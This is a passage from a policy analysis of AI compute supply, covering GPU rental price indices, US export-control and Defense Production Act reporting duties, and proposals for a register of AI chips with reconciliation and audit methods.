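For the H100, the indices based on rental rates and completed deals roughly agree. Silicon Data put the price at $2.77 an hour in October 2026, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for an unnamed index of completed rentals and $3.53 for the median advertised price. Advertised prices are what sellers hope to get, and large customers negotiate.

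The disagreement over the newer B200 is much larger. Ornn's price was $2.31 in early March, according to the investor Tunguz (2026), whereas Silicon Data's was $5.04 in the middle of that month. Ornn's price then more than doubled in about six weeks. From January to late October, it rose by 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Silicon Data's rose by a third, from about $4.40 in January to $5.86 in early October. Spot rentals may fall further than on-demand rates when capacity is plentiful and rebound more when it is scarce, which could explain the difference, but neither company has published enough to confirm this. A government that quoted only one of them would tell the public either that prices had doubled or that they had risen moderately.

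The choice of chip makes as much difference as the choice of index. Ornn's H100 price rose by 35% over the same period and its H200 price by 160%, probably because buyers were competing for the H200's extra memory. An index of H100 prices alone would have missed most of the H200's rise.

Some indices also have rules that are sensible in normal times but would work badly in an emergency. Under CF Benchmarks' draft, the index drops any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted figure, to guard against typing errors. If fewer than five providers remain, the index repeats its previous value. So if every provider raised its prices by half within an hour of alarming AI news, the index wouldn't move. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a similar rule for rejecting implausible jumps.

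Futures could eventually add a forecast, since CME planned contracts running up to 36 months ahead. Kutler (2026) reported a launch date of 5 October, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, published by The Information, reported that the exchange would not have regulatory approval in time. At the end of October, the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, had more than 100 responses to its request for input, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). The EU-regulated contracts began trading in December. Because compute has so few large buyers and sellers, futures prices may reflect the views of only a handful of companies for some time.

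### How short was compute in 2026?

According to CNAS, AI companies were usually limited by power for data centres in 2024 and 2025, but by early 2026 they were limited by the supply of chips. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from four million to three million because there wasn't enough packaging capacity. CNAS also lists 16 statements in which executives described shortages. These statements may overstate the problem, since chip buyers want their suppliers to expand and chip sellers want investors to hear that demand is strong.

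Rental prices are better evidence, because they don't depend on what anyone says they need. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though Nvidia had released better chips. By February there were no H100s left to rent on demand. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which blends prices from many kinds of seller, didn't reveal the shortage, as it was $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March.

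Higher demand and constrained supply both contributed to the rise. Memory became so expensive that makers of AI servers raised their prices sharply, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. The two causes are hard to separate because AI caused much of the rise in memory prices.

In SemiAnalysis' price history, one-year contracts for the H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The 2026 price was higher than in late 2024, which is striking for a chip of that age, but CNAS slightly overstates the rise when it says that the H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than several years earlier.

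The shortage had not eased by late autumn. In October an executive at Nebius, a neocloud, said he expected to sell all the capacity due in 2027, according to 고 in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*. At the end of November EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave "implied" prices of $2.95 for the H100 and $9.52 for the B200, but it didn't name the index, and the B200 figure is far above any other. All this makes a real shortage close to certain. Its size is less certain, and TSMC's "three times" is only a supplier's impression of its own order book.

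### What a public report could use

Three measures would work reasonably well together: the price of a one-year contract for two or three named chips, the share of rentable capacity that is still free, and the wait for a standard order, such as 64 GPUs. Each covers a weakness in the others. In February 2026, no on-demand H100s were free, so the free share could fall no further, but contract prices were still climbing. If prices rose while plenty of capacity was free, officials could suspect that sellers were holding it back. The wait would indicate how soon buyers could expect capacity, although publishing it could set off hoarding. Orders and backlog should stay out of the headline figures until somebody has removed duplicate orders.

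Cloud companies could supply all three measures without help from their customers. These would show whether compute was getting scarcer, but not how much more people needed. If a developer that needs 1,000 GPUs asks two cloud companies for 1,000 each, the sellers' reports add up to 2,000. Naming the customer in both reports would flag a possible duplicate, but only the customer knows whether it wanted one cluster or two. The largest companies also use much of their compute themselves. A team at Google that is waiting for TPUs pays no rent and places no outside order, so sellers' figures don't include its need.

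The biggest buyers would therefore have to report as well, but the list could be short because a few AI developers and cloud companies account for most of the demand. Each could state how much more compute it would buy or rent at current prices, across all suppliers, and how much of its existing compute was idle. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate their needs, especially if they thought officials might use the answers to ration chips. Officials could check these claims by comparing what each company said it needed with what it paid for when capacity next became available.

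## What must companies already report to governments?

In September 2024 the US government proposed that the biggest owners and users of compute should report to it every quarter. The proposal stalled, and companies' current reporting duties are narrower. Most of them come from US export controls, so they apply when a chip leaves the United States or when a Chinese company wants to use one. The table shows these duties as of early December 2026.

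| Duty | Who reports | What they report | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on AI development | US companies with very large training runs or clusters | Current and planned activity | Quarterly | Proposed in 2024, stalled |
| Industry surveys | Any company BIS selects | Whatever BIS asks about US industrial capacity | When BIS orders a survey | Possible while the Defense Production Act is in force |
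| China licences for H200-class chips | Exporters | Past US shipments, effect on US supply, remote users | With each application | In force since January 2026 |
| Shipments to US-headquartered companies in five countries | Probably exporters | Parties, product, TPP, quantity, date | Monthly | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Malaysian data-centre disclosure | Data-centre operators | Imported GPUs, electricity use | Not settled | Planned |
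| Chip Security Act | Exporters | Chips that have moved or that somebody has tampered with | When they find out | Bill |

Malaysian data centres would report to their own government. All the other information goes, or would go, to BIS. None of these reporting duties leads to a published count of chips.

### The power to demand information

The 2024 proposal rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the president get what national defence needs from private industry. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The power expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. An executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. BIS uses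 it to survey industries about their production, supply chains, finances and jobs.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to find out who was building "dual-use foundation models" (large, general-purpose AI models that could pose serious security risks) and who owned large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent model developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. BIS called the survey a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and proposed a permanent scheme in the Federal Register in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

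Under that scheme, a company would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report any cluster whose machines were linked at over 300 gigabits per second and could together perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That much computing power equals about 50,500 H100s if the operations use 8-bit numbers and twice as many if they use 16-bit numbers. BIS didn't specify which.

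Each company would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October with its current activities and its plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. If BIS told the company that its answers were incomplete, the company would have had another 14 days to correct them. A company that reported on 15 April might therefore not have given full answers until the end of May, which is much too slow for an emergency. The advance notice would have been more useful, because officials who faced an emergency in May would already have known which large clusters companies planned to acquire by October.

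Biden's order required owners to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but BIS's list of topics for its questions included neither. The list covered training, safety tests, cybersecurity and the ownership of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS could have added questions about hardware, because the list was not exhaustive, but the proposal was mainly about models. The proposal would also have left many chips unreported. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would not have had to report any of them, and Nvidia would not have had to report its sales.

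BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the scheme would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's work, which is a small burden for companies of that size.

BIS gave only a vague range, "between zero and 15", even though it had surveyed the industry seven months earlier. It cited a public tally on Epoch AI's website for its statement that virtually no existing model reached the training threshold. Confidentiality may explain both choices, because Section 705(d) prohibits BIS from publishing or disclosing what companies submit in confidence, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

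The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. But section 705 does not depend on that order, so BIS could still send a new survey to chip suppliers. Questions about production and stocks would fit the Act's purpose better than questions about safety tests did.

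### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The Act has always had an expiry date, though a few of its provisions are permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four, and section 705 is not among them. The Act lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

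The next extension appears to have come in a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) produced a draft on 2 August with a section extending the Act, alongside other extensions that ran to 11 December. Congress passed the law as the *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027*, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

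Since then, the government has behaved as if the Act were still in force. On 22 October Trump announced that his administration would use the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. In November the Department of War and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to a release carried by Newsroom America. The release doesn't mention section 705, but BIS normally relies on that section for its industry surveys.

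The Act was therefore very probably in force at the start of December 2026, though perhaps only until the 11th. On 3 December, Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March 2027. A House committee approved a longer-term rewrite, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to 0 in April (Levin, 2026), but the bill will expire unless Congress passes it before a new Congress begins on 3 January. A budget dispute unrelated to AI could leave the US government without its broadest power to demand chip data, as the 2025 lapse did for several weeks.

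### Supply certificates for exports to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse applications to export certain AI chips to China and Macau. It now considers each application case by case if the chip is already on sale in the United States, has a TPP below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's main Blackwell chips are too powerful.

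Of all the duties in force, this one comes closest to a report on supply. The applicant has to provide:

- the number of units of that model shipped so far to commercial customers for use in the United States
- a certification, with supporting data, that the exports won't delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times
- a certification that the exports won't divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users
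- evidence that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as US customers have.

BIS gives two versions of the 50% cap. Its introduction to the rule applies the cap to the quantity of product shipped, while the regulation itself applies it to total TPP, counted from the first US shipment to the date of the application. For a single model, both versions give the same limit. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. The limits would differ if BIS let an applicant pool two models. If US customers had also received a million chips with half the H200's TPP, the applicant could use the whole pooled TPP cap to send China 750,000 H200s.

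The cap also rises with US sales, so it limits China's share of a chip model's sales rather than the amount of compute China can buy.

The certification on foundry capacity is much harder to check than the cap, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. TSMC makes both Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. When its lines are full, as they were for much of 2026, a wafer of H200s for China could well replace a wafer of Blackwells for a US customer. An exporter that sold H200s from existing stock could honestly certify that it had diverted no capacity, but one that ordered new H200s would find this harder to show. The certification also covers only foundries, although memory was scarce too. The promise not to delay US orders partly makes up for this, since a memory shortage would delay them.

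Applicants must also list any remote users that are in China or seven other countries, or that have parent companies there, and describe how the buyer screens its customers and the physical security where the chips will go. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, to confirm their performance. The rule doesn't require the laboratory to count the chips or find out where they end up.

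BIS says it will routinely check the relevant parts of the certifications. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year. It estimates that its general application form takes about 30 minutes to complete, which looks far too low for an application that requires evidence about foundries worldwide.

None of this information normally reaches the public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The applications also give BIS figures only for models that somebody wants to sell to China. A company that applied to export H200s would have to disclose its US shipments of H200s but not of Blackwells. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) indicates that this route to a licence for exports to China remained available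 after the wider changes of November.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's rule on rented compute is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. This threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked sites. National Law Review explains that the control can also apply to chips already in place, so a data centre that later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company needs authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

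To enforce this, BIS relies heavily on customer checks. A supplier must obtain information on how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them, and give it to BIS on request. If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships. These checks should lead companies to keep much better records of who uses their chips. But the companies hold the records until BIS asks for them, so officials would not already have them in an emergency.

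The rule requires monthly reports on shipments to US-headquartered companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in these countries, and exports to most other buyers there now need a licence.

Katten's summary is inconsistent about who files the reports. Its list of key points assigns the duty to the US-headquartered recipients, but its fuller explanation assigns it to the exporter. The exporter seems more likely because, as the seller, it has most of the required details in its own records. The first reports would have been due on 1 December and covered only 12 days.

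Together with licence applications, these reports could give BIS a fairly complete record of new legal shipments to the five countries. US-headquartered buyers would appear in the reports and most other buyers in the applications. Adding the two could overcount shipments, because a company may ship less than its licence allows. The record would also leave out every chip that arrived before 19 November, and so most of what officials wanted to know in the Kimi K3 case, which concerned servers already in Thailand.

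According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, doesn't count towards the need for a licence under the rule. To claim this exemption, the supplier must file an online report. Katten says the report must include the customer, the TPP provided and the customer checks performed. Katten also warns that BIS contradicts the exemption in its introduction to the rule, which says operators will need a licence after 90 days. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also now need a licence, unless only preapproved companies take part.

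### What foundries tell BIS

Chip factories (foundries) already report some information to BIS. BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* in January 2025 to stop Chinese companies from secretly ordering advanced chips through other companies. The rule created a class of "authorized" chip designers, who face fewer restrictions when using foundries. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, these designers must agree to give the foundry specified information, which the foundry must then report to BIS.

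Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither authorized nor on BIS's separate list of approved designers. Holland & Knight notes that designers from Israel and some other countries cannot become authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

These reports usefully give BIS data from early in the supply chain. But they are meant to screen out suspicious designers, and they probably contain the least about the companies that matter most for a count. The arrangement that ArentFox Schiff describes applies to authorized designers, which are mostly smaller companies. Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent company and Amazon were on the separate list of approved designers that BIS published in January 2025. BIS could presumably extend the arrangement to approved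 designers, and the foundries would already know where to send the data.

### Malaysia's plan and the Chip Security Act

Malaysia's data-centre industry is large and growing fast, and it accounted for 35% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the GPU requirement will cover only those subject to US export controls. The Digital Ministry expected to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

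Electricity figures would help officials check the number of chips a site declares. An H100 needs about 1,500 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site that declared 20,000 of them would draw roughly 30 megawatts when they were all busy. If it drew only 5 megawatts for months, officials would have reason to ask whether the chips were idle or had gone somewhere else. But the exemption for other GPUs weakens this check, because if a site also had thousands of Huawei chips that it didn't have to declare, their electricity use could hide the missing H100s.

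Malaysia would also learn little about tenants from the plan unless the law required operators to identify them. Johari said his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China but was gathering them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper this was understandable, because operators had not had to disclose their customers before and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan thought Malaysia should begin by setting up a secure, confidential way to report.

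US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In its original form, the bill would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location before shipping them abroad. Licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department could also record where exported chips were and who was using them, which would create a kind of register, but only for chips sent abroad.

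Neither Katten nor National Law Review mentions a location-verification duty in its guide to exporters' obligations from November 2026, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then. The bill faces the same 3 January deadline as the rewrite of the Defense Production Act.

The EU requires large data centres to report their energy use. Its AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. A developer can reach that total by using many chips for a few weeks or fewer chips for several months, so the notification doesn't show how much hardware the developer has.

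### The missing count

Most AI chips trigger none of the US reporting duties now in force. Suppose Amazon designs 100,000 Trainium chips, has TSMC make them in Taiwan, installs them in Indiana and rents them to Anthropic. The chips are imported rather than exported, the customer is American, and BIS has already approved Amazon as a designer, so the only report the government requires is a customs declaration under a broad product code. The same is true of most of Google's TPUs and of Nvidia chips sold to US data centres.

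This is a large omission, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The US government has better ways to learn about a shipment of servers to Malaysia than about a much larger data centre in Tennessee. That makes sense for export control, which is not meant to keep chips from American companies. But the resulting information would be a poor basis for estimating how much compute was available in an emergency, or for telling the public how fast supply was growing.

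BIS could fill much of the gap without a new law, provided that the Defense Production Act was in force. It could use section 705 to survey the main US chip designers and cloud companies about units made, units delivered and capacity in use. Because there are so few of these companies, the survey could be much smaller than the one BIS has just announced on 3D printing. But BIS took almost three months to send out the 2024 pilot, so it would need to prepare the questions in advance. It would have less leverage over memory makers in South Korea than over their American customers. Section 705(d) would stop it from publishing the companies' confidential answers unless the president decided that keeping them secret was contrary to the national defence.

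## How would a register of AI chips work, and how would errors be caught?

A survey under the Defense Production Act would count chips on one date. Companies would update a register whenever a chip changed hands or moved, so officials could consult it in an emergency without first sending out a survey. BIS has no such register. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for purposes more ambitious than counting, such as enforcing export controls or an international halt to AI development.

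### What goes into a record

Suppose a packaging firm in Taiwan finishes an H200 in March. The firm opens a record with the chip's identifier, model and the date. Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker, which builds it into a machine with seven others and sells the machine to a cloud company. When the cloud company puts the machine in a data centre that another firm runs for it, the record needs to list the cloud company as owner, the other firm as operator and the data centre as the site. The table combines features of several proposals.

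| Event | Who files | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging firm and designer | Opens with identifier, model and date |
| Sale or resale | Seller, with the buyer's confirmation | Owner |
| Installation or move | Operator | Operator and site |
| Scrapping | Owner, with proof of destruction | Closes |

Both sides of a sale need to file, because if only the seller reported, a sale to an invented buyer would look the same as a real one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that if a chip disappears on its way to its final owner, the last company that held it should be responsible. A seller would then want the buyer's confirmation as soon as possible. But the rule would do little if the last holder were a shell company with no assets to lose.

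Scrapping needs its own rule, because an owner who had sold a thousand chips illegally could otherwise report them as broken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would treat a broken chip as working until somebody had certified its destruction. Failure rates would also help officials spot false claims. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so a claim of 5,000 failures in a year would justify a visit. The rate is based on only about five replacements a year, though, so officials would want data from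 larger fleets before relying on it.

Who may read the register is less settled. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the US system for export filings is open to BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs agency but closed to the public. A chip register could start with the same rule and let each company see its own entries. Buyers of second-hand chips would need some access too, perhaps a yes-or-no answer on whether the seller is the registered owner. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse such a database, and suggest exempting small users, whose privacy is most at stake.

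### Why the proposals differ

Shavit wants a government to be able to check that nobody is breaking rules on training large AI models. Inspectors would pick chips at random and examine logs of their activity, so they would need a directory of every chip and its owner. The directory would start at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make suitably advanced chips in 2023. Packaging plants are less concentrated, so Shavit also wants wafers tracked on their way there. No single government could monitor all this, so Shavit proposes giving the job to an international consortium.

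The broader aim of Sastry and colleagues is to let policymakers see how much compute various companies and countries have. Producers, sellers and resellers would report chip transfers to a ledger, and auditors would look for missing chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system for two rival governments that don't trust each other. Each would declare its chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras or security features on the chips would then show whether they had moved. The report favours tracking chips over searching for data centres because a secret data centre may be hard to find, and because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a few ordinary-looking buildings could replace a conspicuous one. This is a good reason to start with chips, but in an emergency officials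 would still need to know which buildings the chips were in.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose two systems in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Under a "supply registry", chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales, mainly so that governments could see how many chips were being made and where they were going. A separate chain-of-custody database would track each chip after manufacture. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that this is hard because the chips are portable, have many civilian uses and are made in the millions every year, so the database would have to be largely automatic.

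Under the MIRI treaty, each government would register its clusters above a small size within 120 days, listing their location, the type and quantity of chips, how the chips are connected, and serial numbers where available. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every powerful chip, but decided that few would be left unregistered once governments had catalogued the clusters. Advance notice and approval make sense in a treaty meant to stop AI development. If the aim is only to count chips, a report within a few days of the move would be enough, and companies would object to it much less.

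### Chips, clusters or supplier totals

These proposals come down to a choice about what one line of the register describes.

| One line describes | Who files | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip | Everyone who handles it | Catching resale, smuggling and double counting | Tens of millions of records |
| A cluster | Owners or operators | Where compute is and who runs it | Misses chips in storage and small sites |
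| A supplier's total | A few designers and manufacturers | How much exists and how fast it is growing | No locations after the first sale |

Supplier totals are by far the easiest data to collect, because a dozen companies could file them every month from records they already keep. But the totals wouldn't show officials which data centres in Thailand, for example, have advanced chips. A cluster register would show this, but at recent growth rates it would often be well out of date between the treaty's 90-day updates.

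Identifiers for individual chips are mainly useful against deception. Suppose an owner declares 5,000 H200s at each of two data centres but has only 5,000 in total, and trucks them from one site to the other before each inspection. A register of clusters would show 10,000 chips, and inspectors would confirm that number. A list of identifiers would show the same chips at both sites.

Any register would start with a backlog of chips that companies had already sold. Because the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, a register of only that year's new chips would have covered about two-thirds of the stock by the end of December but missed every older server. To find those, Scher and colleagues would go through several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. They would also start with the biggest sites, registering clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more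 on the first day, those of 1,000 or more by day 10 and those of 100 or more by day 100. Nobody has tried this timetable, and the first-day target looks optimistic unless governments have done much of the work beforehand.

### How to reconcile three counts

Reconciliation means comparing reports from different points in the supply chain. Suppose that in one quarter packagers report finishing 1,060,000 chips, designers report shipping 1,000,000, and buyers report installing 930,000. These totals can differ even if every report is accurate, because some chips fail their final tests and others are in a warehouse or on an aeroplane when the quarter ends.

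Real figures for these losses and delays are hard to come by, so the amounts in between are invented:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| **Packagers report finishing** | **1,060,000** |
| Failed tests after packaging | −20,000 |
| Increase in designers' stock | −35,000 |
| Unexplained | −5,000 |
| **Designers report shipping** | **1,000,000** |
| Increase in chips in transit or at server makers | −45,000 |
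| Increase in buyers' uninstalled stock | −15,000 |
| Returned as faulty | −2,000 |
| Unexplained | −8,000 |
| **Buyers report installing** | **930,000** |

The stock lines show the increase in stock over the period, not the total. If buyers had 50,000 chips in storage at the start of the quarter and 65,000 at the end, stored chips account for only 15,000 of the gap. An official who subtracted all 65,000 would account for 50,000 chips too many, enough to hide a large theft. The form therefore has to ask for stock at both the start and the end of the period.

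The explanations leave 13,000 chips unaccounted for, or about 1.2% of what the packagers finished. If they were H200s, even this small share would have about 17 times as much TPP as a data centre can rent to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a US licence.

A remainder of this size could arise because a packager sent its figures a week late or a buyer left out one site, so it doesn't prove smuggling. Differences in definitions can cause much larger gaps. If a company counted each Blackwell package as two GPUs, as Nvidia's chief executive did, the resulting error would be far larger than any other discrepancy.

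Officials would learn more from the next few quarters' reports. Chips that missed one quarter's report because of late paperwork turn up in the next, so the remainder should shrink or go negative. If 13,000 chips really disappear every quarter, the running total reaches 52,000 after a year and keeps rising. This test is too slow for an emergency, which is a good reason to start collecting reports well before one.

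Memory makers' own sales records provide another check. If all 1,060,000 chips were H200s, with six memory stacks each, they would contain 6.36 million stacks. If memory makers had delivered 6.6 million, the extra 240,000 would be enough for 40,000 chips, although some would be spare stock or stacks that packagers had ruined. If a packager left 100,000 chips out of its report, the surplus would grow by 600,000 stacks, and somebody would surely ask why.

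Factories could in theory make chips without reporting them. Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely, but suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and large users' purchase records, partly through surprise audits.

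Counts can also match when something is wrong. If a buyer smuggles 5,000 chips to another country and reports them as installed, the packager, the designer and the buyer will all report the same number. Comparing totals won't catch this, so somebody has to check in person that the chips are where the buyer says they are.

### Looking at the chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register with random audits. It points out that training a leading AI model takes a great many chips, so random checks would probably reveal diversion on that scale without inspectors having to see every chip.

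Random audits are likely to catch large diversions but can easily miss small ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 registered chips and 500 of them are missing. If inspectors choose 60 identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If only ten chips are missing, the chance falls to about 6%, and inspectors would have to check nearly 2,600 chips to raise it back to 95%.

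Inspectors also have to sample from both the register and the racks. They can detect missing chips by picking entries in the register and looking for the chips, but to detect unregistered chips they have to pick chips in the racks and look for their entries.

All this assumes that the chip in the rack matches its label. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. Inspectors who checked only serial numbers could have counted the replicas as real servers.

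A better identifier is a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, which a working chip can use to prove its identity. Advanced AI chips already have one. Checking the key takes longer than reading a sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then using the key to confirm the identity of a powered-on chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip, and they don't expect current security to stop a determined government.

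The same key can be used to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia is already working on a version. But the method can't reach a chip in a crate, so it couldn't verify the warehouse and transit lines in the reconciliation. A smuggler could also interfere with the timing or take over one of the trusted servers.

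Avellar and Grunewald also discuss a much simpler test, in which BIS would pick a chip from the register and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to the nearest US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so the disruption should be modest. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake, and pulling one chip out of a tightly integrated rack of 72 would be awkward.

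BIS couldn't do much of this at its present size. Avellar and Grunewald describe a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027 would be enough. They would let private auditors do much of the work, under an accreditation system that does not exist yet. If chip owners chose and paid their own auditors, BIS would have to repeat some of the audits itself to keep them honest.

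### Do few suppliers make checking easier?

People who favour tracking chips often cite the concentrated supply chain as an advantage, because an agency would have few books to audit and could get to know each company well. They are right about the stages before the first sale. Five designers, three memory makers and TSMC would cover most of the world's production, and an agency could give each of them its own small team.

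With few suppliers, each report matters a lot. If one supplier didn't file, officials would have to estimate its output. Their error might be as small as Epoch AI's for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (15% too low) or as large as its error for Amazon's Trainium2 chips (about 80% too high).

| | Supplier with 5% of output missing | Supplier with 60% of output missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the remaining reports | 950,000 | 400,000 |
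| Error in the total if the estimate is 15% too low | −0.75% | −9% |
| Error in the total if the estimate is 80% too high | +4% | +48% |

In a market with twenty suppliers of similar size, officials could fill a gap by assuming that the missing company had grown about as fast as the others. Nvidia has no peers of similar size, but it publishes detailed accounts, so the 15% error is more realistic for a company in its position. The 80% error is more typical of a small supplier that discloses little. On those assumptions, a missing company of Nvidia's size would throw the total off by about 9% and a missing small supplier by about 4%, a smaller difference than their market shares suggest.

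Without the dominant supplier's report, officials would lose both the total and the names of the buyers of 60% of the chips. No outside estimate could replace the names.

A false report is more dangerous than a missing one, because officials notice a missing report on the day it is due. If the supplier with 60% of output understated it by a tenth, the count would miss 60,000 chips, more than the smaller supplier's entire production. The best defence is that chip designers rely on other companies to make their chips, so officials can compare the reports. A false figure from Nvidia would conflict with those from TSMC and the memory makers unless they all made matching errors. Concentration is less helpful when nearly every designer depends on the same company. If TSMC misunderstood a question on the form, its error would affect the checks on nearly all of them at once.

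Concentration also makes penalties harder to use. For false or missing reports, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose large fines, the loss of export privileges or a ban from the market. The MIRI treaty would halt production at any factory where tracking wasn't possible. A government could impose a ban or a halt on a small chip company, but Nvidia and TSMC know it would be very reluctant to do the same to them, since that would cut off the chip supply of its own AI companies.

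Fines are a more believable threat, but they would have to be enormous. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as serious enforcement the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre compute alone reached that amount every five days in the fiscal year to January 2025. Prosecuting individuals, as in the Supermicro case, may worry executives more.

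### What the checks would miss

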